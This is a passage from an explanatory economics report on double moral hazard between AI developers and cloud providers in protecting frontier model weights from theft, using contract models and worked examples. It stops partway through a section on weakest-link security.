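# Double moral hazard in the security of AI model weights hosted by cloud providers

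## How frontier model weights are hosted and who guards which part

Double moral hazard, a problem in the economics of contracts, arises when two parties each spend money or effort to prevent a loss, neither can see what the other does, and each would bear only part of the loss. It can arise in the security of AI models when the company that trains a model (the developer) keeps it on computers that a cloud company (the provider) owns and guards. A thief may get in through a lapse by either company, and neither can watch all of the other's security work. Standard economic models predict that both will then take less care than would be best for the two of them together.

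In this report, split hosting means that one company trains the model and another owns the computers it is hosted on, while single-owner hosting means that one company does both. Several of the world's most capable models now use split hosting, and foreign intelligence services have reason to want them, so it matters whether economists' prediction about double moral hazard applies here.

### What weights are and why a copy is worth stealing

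The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A computer uses them in billions of multiplications and additions to turn an input into each piece of output, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting the weights of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. They focused on the weights because all the expensive parts of making a model go into producing them, namely computing power, training data and improvements in method. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs makes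 theft worthwhile. A thief who has chips to run the copy and knows the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

Nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND cites one, or perhaps two, leading models whose weights leaked permanently: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024.

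The size of the weights helps the defender. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich call them uniquely defensible for this reason in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Copying two terabytes out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the thief must stay at one megabit per second to avoid notice, it takes about six months.

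### Where the copies sit

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips. The training program also saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals so a crash does not erase weeks of work. Checkpoints go to storage, along with finished versions and backups. Each group of servers that answers customers loads its own working copy. A popular model therefore exists in many places, and RAND lists extra, less well protected copies among the routes to theft. Developers cannot simply disconnect the servers from the internet, because customers expect to reach the model at any hour.

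Renting from several providers puts a model's weights in even more places, because each provider that runs the model needs a copy in its data centres, and a thief needs only one copy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built software that assigns its work to different chips at different cloud companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The chips include Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD.

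### The layers of a hosted system

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. Roughly, the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts there. The table shows the usual division for a developer that rents machines, with an example of how an attacker could use each layer.

| Layer | What it includes | Usual guard | Example of an attack |
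|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Site, power, cooling, entry control | Provider, or the provider's landlord | An intruder plugs a device into a server |
| Hardware | Servers, AI chips, network equipment | Provider, relying on the chip maker's design | Someone tampers with parts before installation |
| Firmware | Built-in software that starts and manages machines | Provider, with updates from manufacturers | Weights leave over the management network |
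| Virtualisation | Software that separates customers sharing a machine | Provider | A hostile program breaks out of its compartment |
| Identity and keys | Accounts, permissions, encryption keys | Both | A thief uses a stolen login with wide permissions |
| Software | Operating system, training code, programs that serve the model | Mostly the developer | An attacker exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library |
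| Staff | Engineers, technicians, contractors | Each company for its own people | An intelligence service bribes or plants an employee |

The division of security responsibility depends on the kind of service. A developer that rents whole machines without virtualisation is responsible for more of the middle layers. The provider is responsible for more when it sells access to the developer's model as a service, as Amazon does with Bedrock. According to Amazon's documentation, Bedrock keeps copies of models in accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot access.

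Identity and keys are the hardest layer to assign. The provider typically runs the system that checks logins and stores keys, while the developer decides who may read what. A thief can get the weights if the developer gives read access to too many people or if the provider's system accepts a forged login, however well the other party does its job. In *Is a misunderstanding of shared responsibility leaving gaps in your cloud security?* (2025), the Australian government warns that duties often overlap and that each side may assume the other is carrying out a task that neither is doing. Its advice does not concern AI specifically, but weights are data in a cloud account like any other.

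Software that both sides depend on causes similar problems. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers (isolated compartments) use Nvidia chips. The flaw let a program escape its container. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) uses the case to show that a flaw in a popular library can expose customers whichever cloud they use. Who had to install the fix depended on who ran the host machine, which varies by contract.

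Detection needs both companies too. The provider sees the traffic leaving the building and the developer knows which large transfers to expect, so a slow leak can look normal to either one. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich list weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for defending among the most urgent areas for improvement in AI data centres.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic's cloud rentals are the largest that public filings show in detail. The November 2026 version of its share prospectus describes contracts that require it to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the Google and Microsoft agreements run to 2033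 and the Amazon one to 2036, and Anthropic can end any of them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy the breach. A developer bound by such terms would have to keep paying a provider if it merely came to think that the provider's security was mediocre.

The fourth large supplier is SpaceX. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus for capacity in two data-centre clusters through May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month. Further deals followed, and by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. These contracts are much easier to leave, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

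Anthropic has also turned to younger and smaller cloud companies. In August 2026 it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a newly launched startup, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. Kobie (2026), in *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*, described a six-year contract with Nscale for 460 megawatts of capacity. *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (CNA, 2026) reported a deal at the end of that month for a data centre in Texas. A third company, Hut 8, is developing that site, so three companies may share the job of guarding the weights there. The Atlantic Council brief cautions that new AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the big three. It also cautions that customers may put quick access ahead of security because AI chips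 are scarce, but it does not measure either effect.

A developer with a dedicated data centre site has no other tenants to worry about and may take over hardware and firmware duties that a cloud company would otherwise keep, but it still depends on someone else's guards and technicians. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own a set of new US data centres for which Anthropic pays rent. Forlini describes a wider programme, Anthropic Direct, under which partners secure the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity for $125.2 billion over five years.

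OpenAI also rents computing capacity. During 2025 it announced large contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and the cloud company CoreWeave. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for a data-centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese group SoftBank, will own and operate (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Its first computing capacity is due in 2028. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's data-centre directory (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*).

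Google, Meta and xAI are the main American developers that run their own data centres. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs. xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, uses the Colossus sites around Memphis. Meta owns most of its capacity but in 2025 also signed deals to rent some from CoreWeave and, according to press reports, Google. Self-hosting removes the boundary between developer and cloud provider, but all three companies still depend on outside chip suppliers and contractors.

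Google and SpaceX each guard the computers that run their own models and also rent computers to Anthropic, a competitor. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, or learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. All three also own shares in Anthropic and are customers for its models, so they have reasons to want its weights kept safe that an ordinary cloud provider would not have.

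### State attackers and RAND's security levels

A state attacker is an operation, run or backed by a government, that sets out to steal from a particular company. Most criminals move on when they meet a well-defended target, because they can get money from another victim. An intelligence service that wants one specific model has no equivalent target to move on to.

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by the people, money and infrastructure behind an operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the strongest category that a system at that level should be able to stop:

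- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who take opportunities as they come.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** the routine operations of leading state cyber agencies.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

To assign defences to levels, the researchers listed 38 ways of getting at weights and asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each category of attacker. A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest of the five categories.

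Money is part of what sets state attackers apart. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Preparation probably matters more. A state builds tools and access over years and reuses them, so each additional attack costs it far less than an outsider would guess from the price of the tools. It can also combine hacking with bribery, break-ins and supply chain tampering, so it can target whichever layer or company is weakest.

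These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the two strongest categories than about the other three. Many of the national-security specialists among them said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known breaches will understate the threat.

RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies, but under split hosting a developer cannot reach SL4 or SL5 alone, because someone else owns the building, the hardware and much of the firmware. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has set up a group to work out what SL5 would require, which includes AI developers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier companies does not reach that level.

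### Effort, hidden effort and moral hazard

In the economics of security, effort means anything a party spends or gives up to make theft less likely, including engineers' salaries and time lost to delays. For example, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*.

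When a tenant keeps a bicycle in the landlord's shed, the tenant can make theft less likely by locking the bicycle, and the landlord can do so by repairing the shed door. Both jobs are a nuisance. If neither person can check on the other well enough to write these jobs into the lease and enforce them, economists call the work hidden effort.

Now suppose the landlord has promised to pay half the price of a stolen bicycle. The tenant would lose only the other half, and so has less reason to use the lock. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot see the care taken. The landlord also has less reason to take care, because the tenant bears half the loss and cannot tell how often anyone checks the door. When both sides of a contract have this problem, it is called double moral hazard.

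In split hosting, the developer is the provider's tenant and cannot easily learn how fast the provider updates firmware or how well it vets the technicians who work near the servers. The Atlantic Council brief notes that cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without any action by the customer, although Microsoft and Google committed in 2024 to publishing the critical ones. The provider does not see how many of the developer's employees can download a checkpoint, or how well they secure their laptops. Each side can learn some of this from audits and from attestation, in which a chip gives cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. How the two sides split a loss depends on their contract, which may cap the provider's liability far below the value of the weights.

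## Why two parties with hidden effort both do too little

Suppose two people run a market stall and split the takings equally. An extra hour of work by either of them would bring in $20, so the hour is worth working if that person values the free time at $12. But that person would keep only $10, so they go home early. Changing the split doesn't solve the problem. If one partner keeps 80% of the takings, that partner works nearly as much as is worthwhile, but the other has little reason to come in at all.

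Bengt Holmstrom proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that when effort is hidden, no way of dividing a team's earnings among its members leads all of them to do enough. The same argument applies to a developer and a cloud provider who divide the loss from stolen weights.

### Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom's model concerns a team whose members each choose how much effort to make. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof, lists the model's assumptions. More effort raises output, with returns that never increase. Everyone sees the team's output, but nobody sees another member's effort, so a contract can make pay depend only on output. The contract must divide exactly the whole output among the members. Each member maximizes pay minus the cost of effort.

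For a team of two, let q₁ and q₂ be the efforts, K₁(q₁) and K₂(q₂) their costs, and x the output. The contract pays the first member s₁(x) and the second s₂(x), and the two payments add up to x.

The first best is the pair of efforts that makes output minus both costs as large as possible. At that point, a little more effort by the first member adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂q₁ = K₁′(q₁)

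The left side is the extra output from a little more effort, and the right side is the extra cost. The first member, however, receives only s₁(x), and so stops at the effort where

s₁′(x) × ∂x/∂q₁ = K₁′(q₁)

Here s₁′(x) is the share of each extra dollar of output that the first member keeps. Both equations can hold at the same effort only if s₁′(x) = 1, meaning the first member keeps the whole extra dollar. By the same reasoning, the second member must keep it all too. But the payments always add up to x, so their shares of an extra dollar add up to 1 and cannot both equal 1.

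Border points out that this short proof covers only contracts in which pay changes smoothly with output. Border's longer proof also covers contracts in which pay jumps, such as a bonus that is lost if output falls a cent below target. Its idea can be shown with two members. At the first best, a member who slacks just enough to lower output by $1 saves about $1 worth of effort, so the contract must cut that member's pay by at least about $1 to deter this. Because nobody can tell who slacked, the contract must cut the other member's pay by as much. The members would then lose $2 between them when output falls by only $1, and they would have to destroy the difference or give it to an outsider.

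### Warranties

Buyers and sellers of durable goods face the same problem, except that their efforts help prevent a loss instead of helping produce an output. In the model in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985), the chance that a product works depends on the quality the seller builds in and the care the buyer takes. The buyer cannot see the quality at the time of sale, and the seller cannot see how the buyer treats the product afterwards.

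*Double Moral Hazard*, a paper by Coricelli and Luini on a warranty experiment, models the problem as a two-stage game. The buyer and seller first agree on a price and a warranty, which is the amount the seller will pay if the product fails. The seller then chooses the product's quality and the buyer chooses how much care to take, each independently. Because the price is already settled, it doesn't affect either choice, so the warranty has to provide all the incentive for quality and care.

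If a washing machine's warranty covers the whole loss from a breakdown, the buyer has no financial reason to clean the filter. Without any warranty, the seller saves money by fitting a cheap pump. The best contract covers part of the loss, so both have some reason to take care, but less than the full reason. This let Cooper and Ross explain why warranties cover only part of the loss. An older theory treated warranties as insurance for buyers who dislike risk, but Coricelli and Luini object that it cannot explain partial coverage. The incentive theory also explains why sellers usually provide warranties themselves instead of leaving them to insurance companies. An insurer's payout would not improve quality, because the insurer does not build the machine.

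*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, a later paper by Cooper and Ross (1988), found that a two-period warranty can produce the first best under certain conditions. The seller chooses quality once, before the sale, while the buyer takes care of the machine for years. Full coverage for a short time can penalize the seller for bad quality, and after it expires the buyer bears the whole loss. Coricelli and Luini doubt that this result is robust, because it rests entirely on that difference in timing. Such a warranty would not help much in split hosting, because a provider has to keep updating firmware and vetting technicians for as long as it holds the weights.

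### The best simple split

If no split produces full effort from both sides, the parties can still look for the least bad one. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995) studied this problem in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, for contracts such as franchises, in which a franchisor maintains a brand and a franchisee runs an outlet under it.

Lafontaine and Raynaud (2002), in *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting*, give a simple version. Each unit of the franchisee's effort adds g to sales, each unit of the franchisor's adds h, and luck does the rest. An effort of q costs either of them q²/2. At the first best the franchisee's effort is g and the franchisor's is h. If the franchisor takes a fraction α of sales, the efforts fall to (1 − α)g and αh. Putting these into the joint surplus and maximising it gives

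α = h² / (g² + h²)

So the party whose effort matters more should get the larger share. If the franchisee's effort is twice as productive, the best contract gives the franchisor a fifth of sales. The franchisee then makes 80% of its first-best effort, and the franchisor makes only 20% of its own. Even under the best split, the party whose effort matters less has very little reason to do its part well.

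Some evidence suggests that real contracts follow this pattern. Lafontaine and Raynaud report that, in studies of franchising, franchisors took a larger share where their own effort mattered more and a smaller share where the franchisee's did. A rival theory, that franchisors take a share to relieve franchisees of risk, predicts larger shares for riskier businesses, but the studies did not find this.

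Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine also showed that a linear contract, meaning a fixed fee plus a constant fraction of output, can do as well as any more elaborate one. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, explain that only a contract's slope affects behaviour near the chosen efforts, and a straight line can match any slope. They add that this works only if output depends on the two efforts through a single combined number. They also cite Kim and Wang's objection that many nonlinear contracts can match the slope equally well, so the argument does not explain why real contracts are linear.

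Carroll and Bolte explain constant shares as a way to protect people who know little about each other. If one party keeps a quarter of the output and can be sure of getting 1,000, the other can be sure of getting 3,000 without knowing how the first one works.

This dispute matters less for theft than for franchising. If a thief either gets the weights or does not, any contract that depends on the outcome amounts to a fee plus a payment after a breach. The dispute would matter again if thefts varied in severity, for instance if a thief might take either an old checkpoint or the newest model.

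Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine also found that adjusting the terms to each partner may gain little. Lafontaine and Slade (2010) write in *Inter-Firm Contracts* that the best share is much more likely to be similar across partners when both sides have hidden effort and neither minds risk. A standard contract is therefore not evidence that a company has ignored the incentive problem.

### The hosting model

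Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, applied double moral hazard to a company that pays a specialist to help protect its computer system. Split hosting has the same structure, with the developer as the client and the cloud provider as the specialist. The model needs only a few quantities:

- **q_D and q_C** are the security efforts of the developer and the cloud provider, each between 0 and 1.
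- **P(q_D, q_C)** is the probability of a breach, which falls as either effort rises.
- **v** is the developer's loss if a thief takes the weights.
- **β** is the loss share, the fraction of v that the provider must pay the developer after a breach.
- **K_D(q_D) and K_C(q_C)** are the costs of the two efforts.

The developer also pays a fixed fee. Its expected payoff is the value of keeping the weights safe, minus its part of the expected loss, its effort cost and the fee:

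v − (1 − β)vP − K_D(q_D) − fee

The provider's expected payoff is

fee − βvP − K_C(q_C)

When the two payoffs are added together, the fee and the compensation cancel out. What remains is v − vP − K_D(q_D) − K_C(q_C), and the first best maximises it. The conditions for that are

−v × ∂P/∂q_D = K_D′(q_D)

−v × ∂P/∂q_C = K_C′(q_C)

The minus signs are there because effort reduces P. Each left side is the expected loss that a little more effort would prevent, and each right side is what that effort would cost. Companies that look after their own payoffs follow different conditions:

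−(1 − β)v × ∂P/∂q_D = K_D′(q_D)

−βv × ∂P/∂q_C = K_C′(q_C)

The developer's condition matches the first best only if β = 0, so that the developer bears the whole loss, and the provider's matches only if β = 1. Hui and colleagues conclude that a plain loss share cannot produce the first best when both efforts are worth having. This is the same result as Holmstrom's theorem, since the two shares, 1 − β and β, would both have to equal 1.

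The fee does not appear in either condition, so a higher fee makes the provider richer but gives it no extra reason to look for intruders, unless the extra money buys something that both parties can check. Careful drafting does not remove the shortfall either. In the model of Hui and colleagues, both efforts fall short even though the provider, which sets the terms, picks the β that is best for the two parties jointly. It picks this β because it can recover the cost of any compensation through the fee.

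### A worked example with separate parts

To put numbers on the shortfall, suppose that each company guards one half of the system and that its effort protects only that half. Hui and colleagues call this arrangement total effort. The breach probability is

P = a(1 − ½q_D − ½q_C)

where a is the probability of an attack. One way to picture it is a thief who tries one of two doors at random, without knowing which has the better lock. Effort q costs either company cq²/2, so the first precautions are cheap and later ones are increasingly expensive.

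Let a = 0.6, v = 100 and c = 100. These figures are illustrative, and the unit of money is arbitrary. Raising one company's effort from 0 to 1 would lower the breach probability by 0.3 and expected losses by 30. The marginal cost of effort at level q is 100q, which equals 30 at q = 0.3, so this is the first-best effort for each company. The breach probability is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.15), or 42%.

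If the companies share the loss equally, each bears only 15 of the 30, so it stops at q = 0.15. The risk rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.075 − 0.075), or 51%. It would be 60% if neither company made an effort, so the shared contract achieves half of the worthwhile reduction in risk.

The table gives the results for other loss shares. The last column is the expected loss plus both parties' effort costs, so a lower figure is better for the pair.

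| Arrangement | Developer's effort | Provider's effort | Breach risk | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 0.30 | 0.30 | 42% | 51.00 |
| β = 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 51% | 55.50 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 51% | 53.81 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 51% | 53.25 |
| β = 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 51% | 55.50 |
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60.00 |

In this example, the breach risk is 51% however the developer and the cloud provider split the loss, even if the developer bears all of it. Shifting liability from one company to the other raises the second company's effort by exactly as much as it lowers the first's. Splitting the loss equally is still the best of these contracts, because two small efforts cost less than one large one.

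That holds only because the two companies are equally good at preventing theft. Suppose the provider can do the same work at half the cost, so its c is 50. The first-best efforts become 0.3 for the developer and 0.6 for the provider, with a risk of 33%. The risk now depends a good deal on how the loss is shared. It is 51% if the provider pays none of the loss and 42% if it pays all of it. The formula of Hui and colleagues for the best share, which follows the same logic as the one for franchises, gives β = 2/3 and a risk of 45%. The two companies would choose this share even though full provider liability gives a lower risk, because full liability would save them 3 in expected losses but add 4.5 to their effort costs. The provider's extra precautions would save only slightly more than they cost, while the developer would drop a few cheap ones that were well worth having.

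In the original example, hidden effort raises the risk by nine percentage points but costs the two companies together only 2.25, about 4% of their joint cost at the first best. They would not pay more than that for audits or a better contract. The increase in risk is larger when the weights are more valuable. If v doubles to 200, the risk falls to 24% at the first best and to 42% under equal sharing, a difference of 18 points.

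Hui and colleagues found that ordinary compensation does work in one case where the system has separate parts. If each half of the system holds a separate half of the value, the provider can pay in full for losses in its own half and nothing for losses in the other. This might be true of customer records stored in two places, but it isn't true of model weights, because a thief who gets a complete copy through either company has taken all of the value.

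### What the result depends on

The calculation treats the total loss as fixed, with the developer receiving whatever the provider pays and no penalty going to an outsider. It also leaves out harm to others. Hui and colleagues extended their model to a provider with many clients, where a breach of one client's system causes losses for the others. Simply sharing the loss fails there too. A client makes too little effort even with no promise of compensation, because it considers only its own loss.

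The model also assumes that effort is hidden, though the companies may still guess it correctly. A developer that knows its provider's costs can work out that the provider will choose an effort level of 0.15, but it cannot enforce a clause that demands 0.3. Hui and colleagues think hidden effort is realistic before an incident, since clients may lack the expertise or resources to verify a provider's security work.

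Both companies are assumed to care only about average gains and losses. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that Holmstrom's theorem can fail when team members dislike risk. A contract can threaten to hold a lottery if output falls short, with one member chosen at random to pay a very large penalty. If members fear the lottery enough, or have enough to lose, they will all work properly. But output in Rasmusen's model depends on effort alone, so the lottery never takes place if everyone works. In the hosting example, a breach happens 42% of the time even at the first best, so the companies would often have to hold the lottery when neither had done anything wrong.

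The companies also deal with each other only once. In repeated dealings each can reward the other for good work, and *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) cites the general result that such rewards can bring about the first best when hidden effort is the only problem. In franchising, according to Lafontaine and Raynaud, the franchisee must expect to gain more from staying in the relationship than from slacking, and the franchisor must be able to judge the work afterwards and end the contract if it is bad. A developer has this power to end the contract with some providers but not others. Anthropic, for example, will soon be able to leave SpaceX at short notice, but not Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

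Finally, compensation is possible only if somebody notices the theft. Similarly, several of the warranty models that Coricelli and Luini review fail if the parties cannot observe whether the product performed. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never learn of the loss. A provider that expects half of all thefts to go unnoticed will behave as if its loss share were half as large. Under equal sharing, its effort in the example would drop from 0.15 to 0.075.

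## How the result depends on the way the two defences combine

The worked example with separate parts assumed that a thief attacks one company and faces only that company's defences. Another thief may be able to attack both companies, or may have to get through one company's defences and then the other's. Both companies still do too little in those cases, but the extra risk can be much larger or smaller than in the example. In one special case, the shortfall can disappear.

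### Varian's three cases

Economists often start from three simple cases, which Varian applied to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrated with the defence of a city. In the total-effort case, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

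In his model, party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ. The two efforts combine into F, which is their sum in the total-effort case, the lower of the two in the weakest-link case and the higher in the best-shot case. The probability that the system works is R(F), which rises with F at a decreasing rate.

With total effort, each party would like to stop where

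vᵢ × R′(x₁ + x₂) = cᵢ

When security depends only on the two parties' total effort, a unit of effort from one can replace a unit from the other. The party with the higher ratio of value to cost does all the work, and the other does none. The party that works still does too little, because it ignores what the system is worth to the other. It may also be the party with the higher costs. Suppose one party values the system at 10 and pays 4 per unit of effort, while the other values it at 2 and pays 1. The first does all the work, because 10/4 is more than 2/1, although the second could do it for a quarter of the cost.

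In the best-shot case, too, one party works and the other relies on it. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of internet backbone routes. To cut off two well-connected points, an attacker has to shut down every route between them, so the attack's success depends on the best-defended route.

Varian's total-effort result is more extreme than the one in the hosting example, where both companies made some effort. This is because he assumes that every unit of effort costs a party the same, while in the example each precaution costs more than the last.

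In the weakest-link case, only the lower of the two efforts counts. Grossklags and colleagues call it the most widely recognised problem of this kind in computer security, and one of their examples is a weak password that lets an attacker into a whole organisation. Neither party gains by doing more than the other, so each matches the other's effort up to the point where more protection is no longer worth its cost. This leaves a range of equilibria, meaning pairs of efforts from which neither party would gain by changing its effort alone. They run from no effort at all up to a limit set by the party with the lower ratio of value to cost.

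Varian shows that if the parties are identical, the highest of these equilibria is the first best, however many parties there are. When two identical builders raise the lowest point of the wall, each gets half of the total benefit and pays half of the total cost, so each prefers the height that is best for the pair.

### Getting past either defence or both

Hui and colleagues use formulas in which both efforts always count for something. It helps to read q as the chance that a company's defence holds against an attack. If a thief can try both defences and needs only one to fail, the weights are safe only when both hold. This is an either-failure breach, with probability

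P = a(1 − q_D × q_C)

If the thief must get past both defences, it is a both-failures breach, with probability

P = a(1 − q_D)(1 − q_C)

Their paper calls the either-failure form "parallel", because the attacker has alternative ways in, and the both-failures form "serial", because one defence stands behind the other. Reliability engineers tend to use the words the opposite way. They say a system is in series if it fails whenever any one part fails.

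The way the two defences combine affects the breach risk even when each company's effort is fixed. With an attack probability of 0.6 and an effort of 0.3 from each company, the breach risk is 29.4% if the thief must beat both defences, 42% if the thief tries one at random, and 54.6% if beating either is enough.

### When either failure is enough

Hui and colleagues change the cost of effort from cq²/2 to cq³/3 for the either-failure case because they found that the best effort under the original cost was zero. In the running example (a = 0.6, v = 100, c = 100), if both companies make effort q, they prevent an expected loss of 60q² but together spend 100q² under the original formula, so any effort costs more than it saves. The cubic formula makes low levels of effort much cheaper, so some effort is worthwhile.

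At the first best, the extra loss prevented by a little more work from the developer equals its extra cost:

av × q_C = c × q_D²

With equal efforts this becomes 60q = 100q², so q = 0.6 and the breach risk is 0.6 × (1 − 0.36), or 38.4%. If the companies share the loss equally, each counts only half of the benefit. The condition becomes 30q = 100q², so effort falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 54.6%. With no effort the risk is 60%, so the companies make half of the first-best effort but get only a quarter of the first-best reduction in risk.

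The shortfall is so large because each company's effort is worth more when the other's is higher. If the provider kept its effort at 0.6, a developer bearing half the loss would choose about 0.42. But the provider also bears only half the loss, and when it reduces its effort, the developer's defences protect less because a thief can more easily get in through the provider. The developer then reduces its effort further, which gives the provider less reason to maintain its own, until both settle at 0.3.

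Making one company bear the whole loss is the worst contract available here. If the developer bears it, the provider has no reason to make any effort. That leaves the provider's side undefended, so the developer gains nothing by defending its own. Both efforts fall to zero and the risk is 60%. In the example with separate parts, a developer bearing the whole loss still made its full first-best effort, because that effort protected half of the system whatever the provider did.

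Less extreme splits cause a milder version of the problem. If the developer bears three quarters of the loss, its effort is only 0.31, barely more than under equal sharing, because the provider's effort has dropped to 0.22. The risk is about 56%.

Zero effort by both companies is also an equilibrium under every split, since neither has a reason to make an effort alone, but this equilibrium is fragile. Under equal sharing, if the provider makes an effort of 0.01, the developer's best reply is 0.055, the provider's best reply to that is 0.13, and their efforts continue to rise to 0.3.

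These results depend a good deal on the cubic cost. With the quadratic cost and a loss of 200 instead of 100, both companies would make full effort in the first best and there would be no risk, while under equal sharing neither would make any effort. A perfect defence is unrealistic, but the calculation shows that the gap can be much wider than 16 percentage points.

### When both defences must fail

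For the both-failures case, Hui and colleagues return to the quadratic cost. The condition for the developer's first-best effort is

av × (1 − q_C) = c × q_D

With equal efforts, this gives 60(1 − q) = 100q, so q = 0.375 and the risk is 0.6 × 0.625², or 23.4%. Under equal sharing, the equation becomes 30(1 − q) = 100q, so effort falls to 0.231 and the risk rises to 35.5%.

Here each company's effort is worth less when the other works harder, which partly corrects the shortfall in effort. A developer that bore half the loss would make an effort of only 0.19 if the provider still worked at 0.375. When the provider cuts back too, the developer's defence more often has to stop the thief, so the developer raises its effort to 0.231.

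If one company bears the whole loss, the other does nothing and the first raises its effort to 0.6. The risk is then 24%, almost as low as at the first best, but the first company is buying expensive precautions while the other neglects cheap ones. The expected loss and both effort costs total 42, compared with 40.8 under equal sharing and 37.5 at the first best. The two companies would therefore prefer equal sharing, which saves them 1.2 between them but raises the chance of theft by more than 11 percentage points. Anyone else harmed by a theft would prefer that one company bear the whole loss.

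Relying on the other company can undo the benefit of having two defences. Hui and colleagues describe a client that buys a web firewall from a security specialist. The specialist is better at this work, so if the two simply share any loss, the client is likely to rely on the firewall and neglect its own controls, even though the two layers are there in case one fails.

The both-failures formula gives unrealistic results when the weights are extremely valuable. If v rises to 200, it implies that one company should make full effort, which eliminates the risk and leaves the other with nothing to do. Hui and colleagues exclude such solutions because no real defence is perfect.

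### A like-for-like comparison

The 54.6% and 35.5% above come from different cost functions, so they aren't directly comparable. The next table uses the cubic cost for all three forms and keeps the other figures unchanged. The last column gives the share of the first-best risk reduction that the companies achieve when they split the loss equally.

| Form of breach | Risk at first best | Risk under equal sharing | Part of the reduction achieved |
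|---|---|---|---|
| Both-failures | 13.2% | 20.3% | 85% |
| Separate-parts | 27.1% | 36.8% | 71% |
| Either-failure | 38.4% | 54.6% | 25% |

Hidden effort therefore does the most damage where the system is already easiest to rob.

The best way to split the loss also depends on the form, so a liability clause that sets one share for every kind of breach cannot suit all three. Suppose the provider's unit cost is 80 instead of 100, with the cost functions that Hui and colleagues chose for each form. With separate parts, the provider should bear 56% of the loss. In the either-failure case it should still bear exactly half, because the strength of the whole defence depends on both companies' efforts and is greatest when the split is even. In the both-failures case its best share is about 92%, because the companies can replace each other's work and a modest cost advantage is enough reason to rely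 almost entirely on the cheaper one.

### Why a strict weakest link escapes the problem

Varian's weakest-link result appears to contradict Holmstrom's theorem. To see how it escapes, put a strict weakest link into the running example:

P = a(1 − the lower of q_D and q_C)

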